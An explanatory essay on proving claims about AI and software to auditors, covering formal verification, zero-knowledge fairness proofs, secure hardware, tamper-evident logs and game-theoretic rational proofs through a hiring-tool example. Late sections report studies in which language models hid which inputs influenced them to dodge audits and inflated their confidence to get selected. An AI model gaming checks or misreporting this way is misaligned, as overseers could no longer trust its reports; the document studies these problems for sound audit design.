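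Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic had its Claude model write proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The work produced 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) in a few weeks.

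The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they turned the expected results of these tests into statements that the compiled programs, given any input under 64 MB, exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer built in). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

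These statements are narrower than "the library is safe". They concern a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor that runs a single thread under Linux with a fixed amount of memory, and a real server may differ from the model. They cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries do. Claude also patched bugs it found, so some of the proofs are about repaired code and don't help anyone still running the old version. A program can also exit normally and give a terrible answer, so a hiring tool that rejected every woman would pass.

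An auditor doesn't need to read a proof that a proof checker's kernel has verified, but somebody does need to read the assumptions the kernel accepts without proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of code from the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model. Those 26,000 lines are still a lot to read carefully, and a mistake in one of them could make the proof irrelevant. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

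Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property that was proved. Even seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, turned out to have bugs despite extensive peer review. Readers could still assume that the researchers behind those projects hadn't proved something trivial, because their reputations depended on it. That assumption is much less safe now that AI can produce proofs in bulk. An auditor who relies on a proof should therefore include the specification in the report, in ordinary language as well as code.

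### Why neural networks are harder

The gate is a few lines of ordinary code, but the model that scores CVs may have millions of weights, and nobody can write an exact specification of a good candidate. Engineers can prove properties of small networks when they can define those properties in numbers. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for experimental networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions, each with 300 hidden neurons. The inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so "the other aircraft is far away" had a precise meaning.

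Fairness between groups also has numerical definitions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, calculate an upper limit on how differently a model treats two groups, using only its weights and some summary statistics about the people. Their simplest case is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. With one feature, the difference between the groups' average scores is at most

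0.25 × |w| × δ + 0.5 × |w| × Δ,

where w is the feature's weight, δ is the difference between the groups' averages for that feature, and Δ is the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. The 0.25 is the steepest slope of the function that does the squeezing.

Suppose the feature is years of experience and its weight is 0.2. Men have one more year than women on average, and nobody is more than 10 years from their group's average. The limit is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. But two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so this limit rules out nothing. If experience is otherwise spread the same way among men and women, the real difference is at most 0.05. The limit is loose because its second term allows for the worst possible spread of individuals around the averages.

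In a neural network, the looseness accumulates from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues tested one network that had a measured gap of 0.007 between men and women, and a limit of 54.79. Another network for the same data had a gap of 0.095, almost 14 times as large, and a limit of 56.99. The researchers acknowledge that deriving tight limits is an open problem. They suggest using the limit as a "fairness score" to compare models of the same design, and lower scores went with smaller gaps in their tests. But they compared only three models of each type on each dataset, and these two networks had nearly equal scores despite very different gaps, so a score is probably not very informative by itself.

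A tool with a low fairness score can still select men and women at very different rates once a pass mark is applied. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but a pass mark of 0.5 selects all of the men and none of the women, giving an impact ratio of 0.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zhang and colleagues mainly aim to let a company prove its fairness score without revealing the model. The technique is easier to follow using the employer's selection rates as an example.

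The employer first commits to its records by publishing a commitment, a short code calculated from the records and a secret random number. The employer can't later find different records that fit the code, and nobody else can work out the records from it. Without the random number, an outsider could guess an applicant's record, calculate the code and see whether it matched.

Each of the 1,000 records contains two numbers. Let f be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let d be 1 if the tool selected the person and 0 if it didn't. The employer claims that, across the committed records,

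Σf = 400, Σfd = 60 and Σ(1 − f)d = 120.

Anyone can calculate from these totals that the tool selected 15% of the women and 20% of the men. The employer must also prove that f(1 − f) = 0 and d(1 − d) = 0 for every record, which is true only if f and d are each 0 or 1. If the software left out the check on d, the employer could enter 21 instead of 1 for one selected woman. This would raise the total for selected women from 60 to 80 and the impact ratio from 0.75 to 1.

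The software then turns the records and equations into polynomials so that a false total would make two of them differ. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. FairZK picks its test points at random from about 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the chance of missing the difference at one point is at most about 3 in 10³⁶. Because a forger can keep trying, cryptographers measure security by the work a forgery would take. FairZK aims for more than 100 bits of security, which means a forgery would take more than roughly 2¹⁰⁰ operations.

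These figures assume that the software contains every check it should. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a review of Miden VM, which runs programs and produces zero-knowledge proofs that they ran correctly. Reviewers from the security firm Trail of Bits found that the VM accepted one input from the prover without validating it. A dishonest prover could have used this gap to forge signatures and steal money. The implementation was unsound in much the same way as a hiring proof that doesn't check d, although the mathematics was fine. Formal verification is a sensible defence, and the review also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library.

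FairZK is fast enough to be practical for some models. Zhang and colleagues used one core of a MacBook Air to prove the fairness score of a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They estimate that an earlier method would need 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a network with only 62,000 parameters. For a small logistic regression model, FairZK produced a proof in three milliseconds and checked it in one. It is fast because it proves a statement about the model's weights and doesn't have to prove what the model does with each person.

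With that shortcut, the proven limit applies to any group of people who fit the summary statistics, which might come from a census. If the employer's applicants are more varied than the census figures allow, the limit doesn't cover them. The statistics can instead come from a private dataset whose owner proves that it calculated them correctly, but that proof doesn't establish that the people in the dataset are real or resemble the applicants.

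An applicant may also want proof that the committed model is the one that scored her, but FairZK leaves that proof for a later step. Proving individual outputs is much slower for large models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system, zkLLM, that takes 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one output of a 13-billion-parameter language model. At that speed, proving the employer's 1,000 screening decisions would take more than 10 days.

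FairZK also has to stop a company from leaving out unfavorable numbers. Its score depends on the largest of several numbers calculated from each layer's weights, so a dishonest company could make its model look fairer by omitting the largest and repeating a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by making the company prove that the list is complete, which is possible because the size of a matrix determines how many of these numbers it has. The same method couldn't prove that a list of job applicants is complete, because no mathematical rule determines how many people applied.

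### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can connect a score to the program that produced it with less computation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor. When the vendor's server loads the hiring tool into a protected part of memory, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program. After the tool scores an application, the processor signs a statement that contains the fingerprint, the score and a random number from the auditor. The random number prevents the vendor from reusing an old statement. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of version 3.

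A valid signature is evidence that a genuine processor loaded this program and that the program produced this score. The fingerprint would have changed in April, which would have exposed the vendor's unannounced switch to version 4. However, a vendor could run version 3 on the protected processor to satisfy the auditor and make the real decisions with version 4 on another machine, so the auditor has to check the signed scores against the decisions that applicants received. The fingerprint must also cover settings such as the pass mark.

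Attestation also has to be recent, because a signature is not evidence about a program the vendor loads later. Marino and Lane warn that information even a fraction of a second out of date increases the risk of wrongly finding a system compliant.

Programs usually run at close to normal speed on secure hardware, so this approach takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof for a large model. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the processor. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel's secure hardware, and anyone with such a key can sign false statements. In 2025 another group extracted keys from newer processors by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory. That attack requires physical access to the server, which a vendor has if it runs its own servers. It would be safer to run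 the tool at a data centre that neither the vendor nor the employer controls.

### Records that another party can re-run

If an employer discovers 30 missing notices in July and adds them to the March log, tamper-evident records make the change detectable. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing one entry in March changes every fingerprint that follows. The employer could still recalculate the whole chain, but if it has sent the latest fingerprint to the auditor every evening, the altered log will not match the fingerprints the auditor received in March.

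All this requires very little beyond storage and some care with personal data. But the chain protects only what the employer wrote down at the time, so if the employer logged a false notice in March, the chain preserves that false notice.

A useful record should also let someone else repeat the decision. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format for decisions by AI agents, software that acts with some autonomy. The format divides an agent's claims into measurements, inferences, analogies and citations. Each type has its own check, which returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

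Suppose the tool rejects an applicant because she has too little experience. The measurement is that she has four years, recorded with a link to her application and a fingerprint of it. The inference is that a rule requiring five years excludes her, recorded with the rule's version number. The citation quotes the rule and identifies the section of the employer's hiring policy that contains it. An auditor can look up the application, run the rule again and compare the quotation with the policy. If the application lists six years, the auditor has found an error that group statistics would probably never reveal.

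Exact repetition doesn't work when a hosted language model makes the inference. The model can answer the same input differently even on its most predictable setting, partly because rounding varies with how the processors group their calculations, and partly because providers update models without notice. For these inferences, Kadaboina's format records the model's name, input and output so that an auditor can run the model again and see how far the new answer differs. This is weaker evidence than repeating a fixed rule, because a different answer doesn't prove that the original record was false.

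The alternative is to ask other AI models whether the first one was right. Kadaboina tested this on short programs. Three Anthropic models, voting by majority, flagged 98 of 100 programs with deliberate bugs, but also 27 of 100 supposedly correct ones. The false alarm rate was 5% on one collection and about 42% on another, perhaps because some of the "correct" programs in the second had real bugs. The test was small, and Kadaboina tuned the instructions on some of the same problems, but the results support using exact checks wherever they are available.

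An auditor should still find out what "verified" means for each type of claim. In Pramāṇa, an agent may claim that an applicant resembles an earlier successful one without recording how similar they are. The check then returns "verified" if the comparison ran, whatever its result. Kadaboina acknowledges this and recommends that regulated users reject such claims.

Kadaboina also checked the rules for creating and disclosing records in a formal model. An exhaustive search of 38,563 possible states found no case in which, for instance, a claim received two final verdicts. This is good evidence that the procedure is consistent, but it does not show whether the applicant has four years of experience. The design assumes that sources are honest, so an employer that controls a source can fill it with false information and the checks will still succeed.

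Kadaboina lists New York's hiring law among rules that require a re-runnable record of every decision. This overstates the law, which requires yearly group statistics. Good records would make those statistics easier to check, but employers can comply without keeping such records.

### Applying the methods to the hiring tool

| Method | What the employer could prove | Trusted parts | What could still be wrong |
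|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The gate releases nobody without a notice in the log | Specification, processor model, proof checker | Some applications may bypass the gate |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed records give rates of 20% and 15% | Cryptography, proof software | The records may be false or incomplete |
| Secure hardware | Version 3 produced these scores | Manufacturer, physical security | Version 3 may misread CVs |
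| Signed records | The March log hasn't changed since March | The outsider who holds the fingerprint | The log may have been false in March |

The publication duty suits these methods best. The employer could post its rates with a zero-knowledge proof, and anyone could confirm the arithmetic without seeing the applications. Most employers don't need this, because an auditor can read the records in confidence and recalculate the rates. The proof would be more useful if the public had to check the figures, or if several employers wanted to pool their results without revealing their applicants to one another.

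For the notice duty, the employer could combine the gate with a tamper-evident log. The proof covers every application that reaches the gate, and the log makes later changes to its entries visible. But a delivery record shows only that a mail server accepted the message. The message may have gone to a spam folder, and a court might not count the server's acceptance as notice.

Proofs and signed records help least with human oversight. An engineer could prove that the "overrule" button works every time, or that the software won't confirm a rejection until the recruiter has opened the application. Signed records could preserve the recruiter's reason for each decision. But the recruiter could still open each application for four seconds and paste in the same reason 820 times without invalidating any of the proofs.

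### Why a small sample can beat a perfect proof

An auditor who checks a proof about committed data has a negligible chance of accepting a false statement. A proof covering all 1,000 records would in practice always expose the 30 missing notices, while a random sample of 50 records would miss all 30 about 21% of the time.

But if the jobs board's 30 applicants never entered the employer's log, the employer can commit to the remaining 970 records and prove, correctly, that each has a notice. That proof cannot reveal the 30 missing applicants. Sampling is the better check in this case because the auditor can draw from the jobs board's and the employer's lists combined, and a sample of 50 names has a 79% chance of including at least one of the 30.

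Doubt about whether the log is complete limits how much confidence any proof can add. If there is a 5% chance that the log omits somebody, the auditor can't be more than 95% sure that everyone received a notice, however strong the cryptography. Raising the proof's security from 100 bits to 200 would make no noticeable difference. The money would be better spent on tracing applicants from outside sources into the log.

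An attempt to prove a claim can also fail when the claim is true. Anthropic published specifications that it couldn't prove for some programs, and those programs may still be safe. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks had a measured gap of 0.000 between two ethnic groups but a fairness score of 9.95. A regulator that required a proven score below 1 would reject it. An auditor should therefore treat a missing proof as a reason to use another method, not as evidence of a violation.

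Proofs also make it hard for an auditor who depends on the employer for future work to misreport the result. Anyone with the proof and the commitment can repeat the check in moments, so a lie would almost certainly be caught. The auditor could still help the employer choose a convenient statement to prove or a convenient list to commit to, so back-checks should concentrate on those choices.

The best remedy for an incomplete log is a second commitment from another party. The jobs board could commit each day to its own list of applicants, before it knows what the employer has recorded. The employer would then have to prove that its log includes everyone on the board's list, with a notice that came before the score. This would have revealed that 30 applicants were missing without making their names public. The board could make mistakes too, so it should send each applicant a signed receipt.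 An applicant who later finds that her number isn't on the list could show the receipt to the regulator.

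## How game theory proves that advice is rational

A computer can check proofs about advice as well as proofs about programs. Suppose an adviser tells a firm what to do and attaches a proof that the firm couldn't do better by doing something else. If the proof passes the check, the firm doesn't have to rely on the adviser's honesty or intelligence. *Rationality authority for provable rational behavior* (Dolev, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2011; longer version 2015) presents the design of a computer system for this kind of advice, called a rationality authority. "Couldn't do better" has an exact meaning in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

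### A game between two firms

A game has players, a list of actions open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each possible result. Suppose two firms sell similar software, and each decides whether to be careful or careless in testing it. The payoffs are profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first:

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
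| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is careless | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If one firm is careless and the other is careful, the careless firm saves the cost of testing and takes customers by charging less, so it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. If both are careless, customers trust neither product and each firm earns 2.

A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A's best reply is to be careless whether B is careful (4 is more than 3) or careless (2 is more than 1). The same is true for B.

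In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own choice. "Both careless" is an equilibrium because if either A or B alone became careful, it would earn 1 instead of 2. If both are careful, A could raise its profit from 3 to 4 by becoming careless, so "both careful" is not an equilibrium.

Both firms would still earn more if both were careful. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains that one player can make alone.

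### The rationality authority

In Dolev and colleagues' design, a "game inventor" presents a game, recommends an equilibrium and supplies a proof. Verification procedures, trusted for their reputation, then check the proof, and each player decides whether to follow the advice. The design is meant for situations such as lotteries and auctions, where people can't always work out their best reply and may have to consult somebody with a stake in their choice.

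The proof has to show that the advice is feasible and optimal. For firm A, being careless is feasible if the rules of the game allow it, and optimal if no other action gives A a higher payoff when B also follows the advice. The proof for the two firms could consist of the payoff table and a comparison of payoffs for each firm.

Suppose the inventor is a trade association that wants both firms to be careful. It can recommend "both careful", but it can't prove that this is an equilibrium, because the checker will reject the statement that 3 is at least 4. However, the checker can't verify whether a careless firm would really earn 4. If the association puts 2.5 in the table instead, the checker will accept "both careful" as an equilibrium.

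The proof also assumes that everyone obeys the rules of the game. An earlier paper, *Game Authority for Robust Distributed Selfish-Computer Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2006), addresses this with a design for software that lets participating computers audit one another's actions and restricts them to moves the rules allow.

Auctions are a good use for such proofs because the auctioneer writes the rules, and one proof about them can cover every buyer. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a buyer. If the best rival bid is $80, she gains $20 by bidding $100, as she would with any other winning bid. If the best rival bid is $110, she can only win by paying $10 more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding $100 is therefore never worse than any other bid. This result is stronger than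 a Nash equilibrium because she doesn't need to guess what the other bidders will do.

Bai, Tadjouddine and colleagues wrote this proof in the proof system Coq (now called Rocq) in *A Proof-Carrying Code Approach to Certificate Auction Mechanisms*. The auctioneer publishes the rules and the proof, and the buyer's software checks the proof before deciding whether to join. However, the buyer gets the proof checker from the auctioneer, who wants her to bid. It would be safer to get it from a third party with a reputation to lose, as in the rationality authority.

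A proof about the rules of an auction may not apply to the software that runs it. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022) reduced this problem with a Coq library that relates an efficient version of an online advertising auction to a more general description of its rules.

### Why checking an equilibrium is easier than finding one

If two firms each have 1,000 possible actions, there are a million combinations. Checking whether one of them is an equilibrium takes 1,998 comparisons, because each firm has 999 alternatives. The difference is larger with more players. Thirty firms with two actions each have over a billion combinations, but checking one takes 30 comparisons.

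An inventor who has the whole payoff table can search it for an equilibrium, but for 30 firms the table has over a billion entries. People describe such games more briefly, for example by saying that each firm's profit depends on its own action and those of three competitors. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) proves that, for games described this way, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which nobody acts at random. NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly.

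Some games only have equilibria in which players act at random. Suppose a firm can hide faulty stock in either of two warehouses, and an inspector has time to visit only one. The inspector scores 1 if she finds the stock, and the firm scores 1 if she doesn't. If the firm always used the first warehouse, the inspector would always go there, and the firm would want to switch. In the equilibrium, each of them chooses a warehouse by tossing a coin. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, both warehouses give a player an average score of 0.5, so neither player gains by switching.

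John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy. For two players with 1,000 actions each, it means calculating the average payoff of every action against the other player's probabilities. This takes about two million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

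Finding an equilibrium can be much harder. Chen, Deng and Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that the problem is "PPAD-complete" even for two players. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but it may be at the end of an enormously long path. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the problem can't be NP-complete, because NP problems are yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. It is still about as close to NP-complete as a problem that always has a solution can be.

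Settling for an approximate answer doesn't necessarily help. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the problem remains PPAD-complete even when the inventor only has to find choices from which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. Researchers are still extending these results, and *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) concerns the search for one type of equilibrium.

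These results are about the hardest cases. Computers can quickly solve many games of practical interest, including all two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as the warehouse game. The inventor is most useful when a game is too hard for the player to solve but the inventor has already found an equilibrium, perhaps because it has faster computers or designed the game around that equilibrium.

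### Why it is harder to prove that an equilibrium is the best

A game can have several equilibria, and some may be better for everyone than others. Suppose two firms must each choose a file format, X or Y. If both choose X they earn 2 each, if both choose Y they earn 3 each, and if they choose differently they earn nothing. "Both X" is an equilibrium, because a firm that switched alone would earn nothing. An inventor who profits from format X could recommend it with a valid proof that "both X" is an equilibrium and never mention that both firms would earn more with Y.

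With only four combinations, the firms can find the better equilibrium themselves, but doing so is hard in general. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) to determine whether a game has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff, even when there are only two players and both have the same actions and payoffs.

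The proof turns a logical formula into a game. The game always has an equilibrium in which both players choose an action called f and earn 0. If some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true, the game also has an equilibrium in which each player earns 1 on average. If no assignment does, the equilibrium at f is the only one.

Suppose the inventor recommends f and claims that nothing is better. To prove this, it must show that no assignment makes the formula true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such formula. But a rival adviser who has found a better equilibrium can show it to the players, who can check it quickly.

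A player can ask several advisers for equilibria and choose the best one that passes the check. This doesn't guarantee finding the best equilibrium, but an adviser who recommends a poor one risks being outdone by a competitor.

### Proofs that hide what the players want

Players may not want to reveal their payoffs. If firm A sees the whole payoff table, it learns how much B would lose by being careful, which could help A in a price war. But A needs only its own payoffs and B's recommended action to check that its recommended action is a best reply. A verification procedure could confirm that the advice is also a best reply for B without revealing B's payoffs to A.

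Dolev and colleagues' design includes verification methods that don't reveal private preferences, some of which resemble zero-knowledge proofs. For example, B could commit to its payoffs and prove that one of them (2) is higher than another (1) without revealing either number. A would still have to trust that the hidden numbers are B's real payoffs.

The advice itself can also reveal information about the firm. Suppose the second warehouse is larger, so the firm scores 2 for hiding its stock there and 1 for hiding it in the first, or 0 if the inspector finds it. In equilibrium, the inspector visits the first warehouse a third of the time and the second two-thirds of the time. The firm then averages two-thirds at either warehouse, so it gains nothing by favouring one. An inspector who receives this advice can work out from her probabilities that the firm values the second warehouse twice as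 much as the first, even if the proof reveals nothing more.

### Paying for a true answer

A rationality authority proves that advice is good for the person who receives it. In *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012), a verifier instead makes it profitable for an adviser, called the prover, to tell the truth. The prover answers a hard question, and the verifier pays an amount that depends on the answer and a random test. The verifier never confirms that the answer is correct, but the prover earns the most on average by answering correctly.

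One of the questions is how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. If the formula has 20 variables, they can be set to true or false in 1,048,576 ways. The prover reports how many of these assignments make the formula true. The verifier tests one at random, then pays the prover according to Brier's rule, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to score forecasts.

The same method works for violation rates. Suppose a firm has made a million decisions, and a share p of them broke some rule. The firm knows p and reports a rate r, which may be false. The verifier then checks one decision at random. Let X be 1 if that decision was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. The firm's reward is

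1 − (X − r)².

The verifier finds a violation with probability p, in which case the reward is 1 − (1 − r)². Otherwise, the reward is 1 − r². The expected reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The firm's report only affects the last term, which is zero if r equals p and reduces the reward otherwise. The best report is therefore the true rate. If p is 0.05, the firm can expect the following:

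| Report | Reward if no violation (95%) | Reward if violation (5%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.9525 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

If the firm cares only about its expected reward, the verifier learns the exact rate after checking one decision. By sampling alone, the verifier would need to check about 1,800 decisions to estimate a 5% rate to within one percentage point.

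The verifier must choose what to check without regard to the report. If it trusts firms that report zero and pays them the full reward of 1 without checking, a firm earns more by reporting zero than by reporting the truth, which earns 0.9525. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, found a similar problem when they asked language models which parts of an input had influenced their answers. If a verifier mostly checks the parts that a model reports as important, the model can avoid checks by reporting that nothing was important. When told the payoffs, models almost always chose to hide the influences under this rule, and to report them truthfully when the checks didn't depend on the report. A verifier can still check some reports more than others, as long as it reserves some of its checks for a random selection.

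### The utility gap

The reward's weakness is that lying costs the firm little. Reporting zero instead of 0.05 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025. If the maximum reward is $1,000, the firm loses an average of $2.50 by hiding 50,000 violations.

A firm that doesn't know its violation rate might not bother to find out. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) warn in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* that a prover facing a small loss may "get lazy" and send a default answer. If counting the violations costs $500, the firm earns more here by reporting zero.

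*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) measures this weakness by the "utility gap". If the maximum reward is 1 and the utility gap is u, a wrong answer reduces the prover's reward by at least 1/u. Confusingly, a smaller utility gap is therefore better. The false report of zero loses the prover 1/400, but u has to allow for the smallest loss from any wrong answer. If the verifier counts a report as wrong when it is off by at least one percentage point, the smallest loss is 0.01², or 0.0001, so u is 10,000.

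Smaller errors matter when a decision depends on a cutoff. Suppose a customer only buys from firms with a violation rate below 5%. A firm with a true rate of 5.1% loses four millionths of the maximum reward by reporting 4.9%, or less than half a cent out of $1,000. The firm will lie if the customer's business is worth more than that.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested this with language models in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using the same reward formula. Each model reported how confident it was that its contribution was relevant, and a coordinator selected the two with the highest reports. When models were rewarded only for being selected, they raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 95.8% of those that could get selected by exaggerating did so. Adding the reward for accuracy cut this increase to 0.070, but 51.6%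 still exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff.

The remedy was to subtract the value of being selected from the payment. In a separate test, software showed the models what each possible report would earn them. With the accuracy reward alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1% when the payment also cancelled the benefit of selection. The remedy works only if the verifier knows the value of that benefit. The verifier can set the value in a simulation, but it would have to guess what a contract is worth to a real firm.

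### Making a lie cost more

The simplest way to increase the loss is to increase the reward. With a maximum reward of $40,000, reporting zero costs the firm $100 on average. The verifier then has to pay an honest firm an average of $38,100, but it could recover most of this by charging every firm $38,000 to take part. An honest firm would gain $100 on average and a lying one would gain nothing. But the honest firm would also have a 5% chance of losing $34,100, and few firms would accept that risk for an average gain of $100.

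Checking more decisions doesn't increase the expected loss from misreporting if the maximum reward stays the same. If the verifier checks 100 decisions and pays the average of the 100 rewards, reporting zero still lowers the expected payment by 0.0025. The payment varies less, so an honest firm is less likely to lose a lot through bad luck.

A prover who is paid for several answers might also lie now to earn more later. Azar and Micali prevent this by keeping the total of all later payments below the smallest possible loss from lying now. If that loss is a trillionth of the first payment, the second payment can be only about a trillionth of the first, which is too little for a real firm to answer the second question.

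The verifier can do better by questioning several provers separately and comparing their answers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. Chen and colleagues showed that for a large class of problems, two provers and three rounds of messages are enough to make the loss from a wrong answer a fixed share of the reward, however large the problem is. An earlier definition of the utility gap had required every departure from the honest strategy to cause a large loss, which even the protocol designed for it didn't achieve. Chen and colleagues require a large loss only when the provers lead the verifier to the wrong final answer.

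The second prover can also earn money by exposing the first. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, illustrate this with a colouring puzzle. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. If the first prover answers no, it gets $1. If it answers yes, it must supply a coloured map, and the verifier asks the second prover whether the colouring is correct. The payments are then:

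- If the second prover approves the map, it gets $1 and the first gets $2.
- If it correctly points out two neighbours of the same colour, it gets $2 and the first gets nothing.
- If it objects wrongly, it gets nothing and the first gets $2.

The second prover therefore earns more by exposing a bad map than by approving it. The first prover knows this, so it answers no when three colours aren't enough and takes the $1. When three colours are enough, it supplies a correct map and gets $2. Lying would cost it $1 in either case, half the most it can earn. The verifier only has to look at two countries.

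This method fails if the provers can secretly share their money, because together they get $3 when the second approves a bad map but only $2 when it exposes one. The verifier needs provers that don't know each other, or at least can't enforce a secret deal.

Some checks work even if the owner doesn't care about money. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can use the owner's evaluations to check a claimed rate. Without help, the auditor would have to evaluate something like 10,000 cases to detect errors of one percentage point. It can instead select those cases at random and have the owner state the result for each. The auditor confirms that the results add up to roughly the claimed rate, then re-evaluates a few hundred of the cases.

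If the claimed rate is wrong by more than a percentage point, an owner who wants the totals to match has to misstate about 1% of the results. An auditor who checks 300 results has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. That chance doesn't depend on the owner's motives, so the check is sound in a way that a reward alone is not. The two sides must also largely agree on what counts as a violation. If they honestly disagree on 1% of cases, the more elaborate protocol that Couteau and colleagues designed for such disagreements can detect an error in the rate only if it exceeds two percentage points.

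## Whether proofs of rationality can show legal compliance

A player who consults a rationality authority doesn't have to trust the adviser, because she can check the proof that comes with the advice. A regulator would like to be able to check a company's claim of compliance in the same way. The company knows its AI system much better than any official does, and it can spend weeks writing a proof that the regulator's computer checks in seconds.

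### From advice to compliance

In a compliance version of the design, the producer takes the game inventor's place and supplies a decision with a proof that the decision obeys the law. A validator runs the proof checker. The auditor confirms that the validator used a sound checker on the right statement and reported the result truthfully. Dolev and colleagues relied on the verifiers' reputations for that assurance.

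Proofs of rationality would share the main advantages of proofs about software and records. They could cover every decision, keep the model secret and make it hard for the auditor to lie.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern to regulation. Shlomi Dolev worked on both designs, and the newer paper credits the older work on game-theoretic rational behaviour. In what the paper calls "proof-carrying output", a named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. The signed inputs x and the AI system's output y comply when φ(x, y) = 1.

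For the notice duty in the hiring example, x could be the mail server's signed delivery records and y the list of applicants the tool is about to score. The rule φ would equal 1 if every applicant in y had a notice delivered at least 10 business days earlier. After a validator checks the proof, and before acting on the output, the employer records a commitment to the rule, the output, the proof, the validator's software version and the time in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The employer reveals the proof only in an audit. It can't later swap the proof for a better one or deny having made the decision.

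Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* outlines a similar idea, in which an AI agent attaches a proof that its action satisfies an agreed policy.

However, a proof in the rationality authority establishes that no other action would give the player a higher payoff, whereas a proof in proof-carrying output establishes that an output satisfies φ, which doesn't involve payoffs. Avni and colleagues therefore keep the division of labour but no longer prove rationality. They use "compliance" to mean only this machine-checkable relation, not the broader practice of assuring that an organisation obeys the law.

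### What a compliance proof takes for granted

For a proof to show compliance, the legal duty has to be exact. Avni and colleagues accept two kinds of rule: logical statements about limited collections, such as "every applicant on this list has a notice", and statements about recordings of limited length, such as "whenever a pedestrian came within 10 metres, the car began to brake within half a second". A duty of "adequate" oversight is neither, because of its open texture.

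The best reply is that the authority can remove the doubt by publishing φ. If a legislature declares that a notice is sufficient whenever φ holds, a proof of φ shows that the notice is sufficient. This works well for tax rates and deadlines, but for oversight it shifts the difficulty to whoever writes φ. Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude the correctness of the rule from their framework.

A wrong rule can do harm even when every proof about it is valid. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) studies competition between an AI agent that seeks users' approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. By the audit's own scoring, the second agent never does worse than refusing to act. But suppose the audit gives unfair rejections a weight of 1 and losses of privacy a weight of 0.5. An action that prevents two units of unfair rejection and causes three units of privacy loss scores 2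 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent takes it. People who weigh the two harms equally end up one unit worse off.

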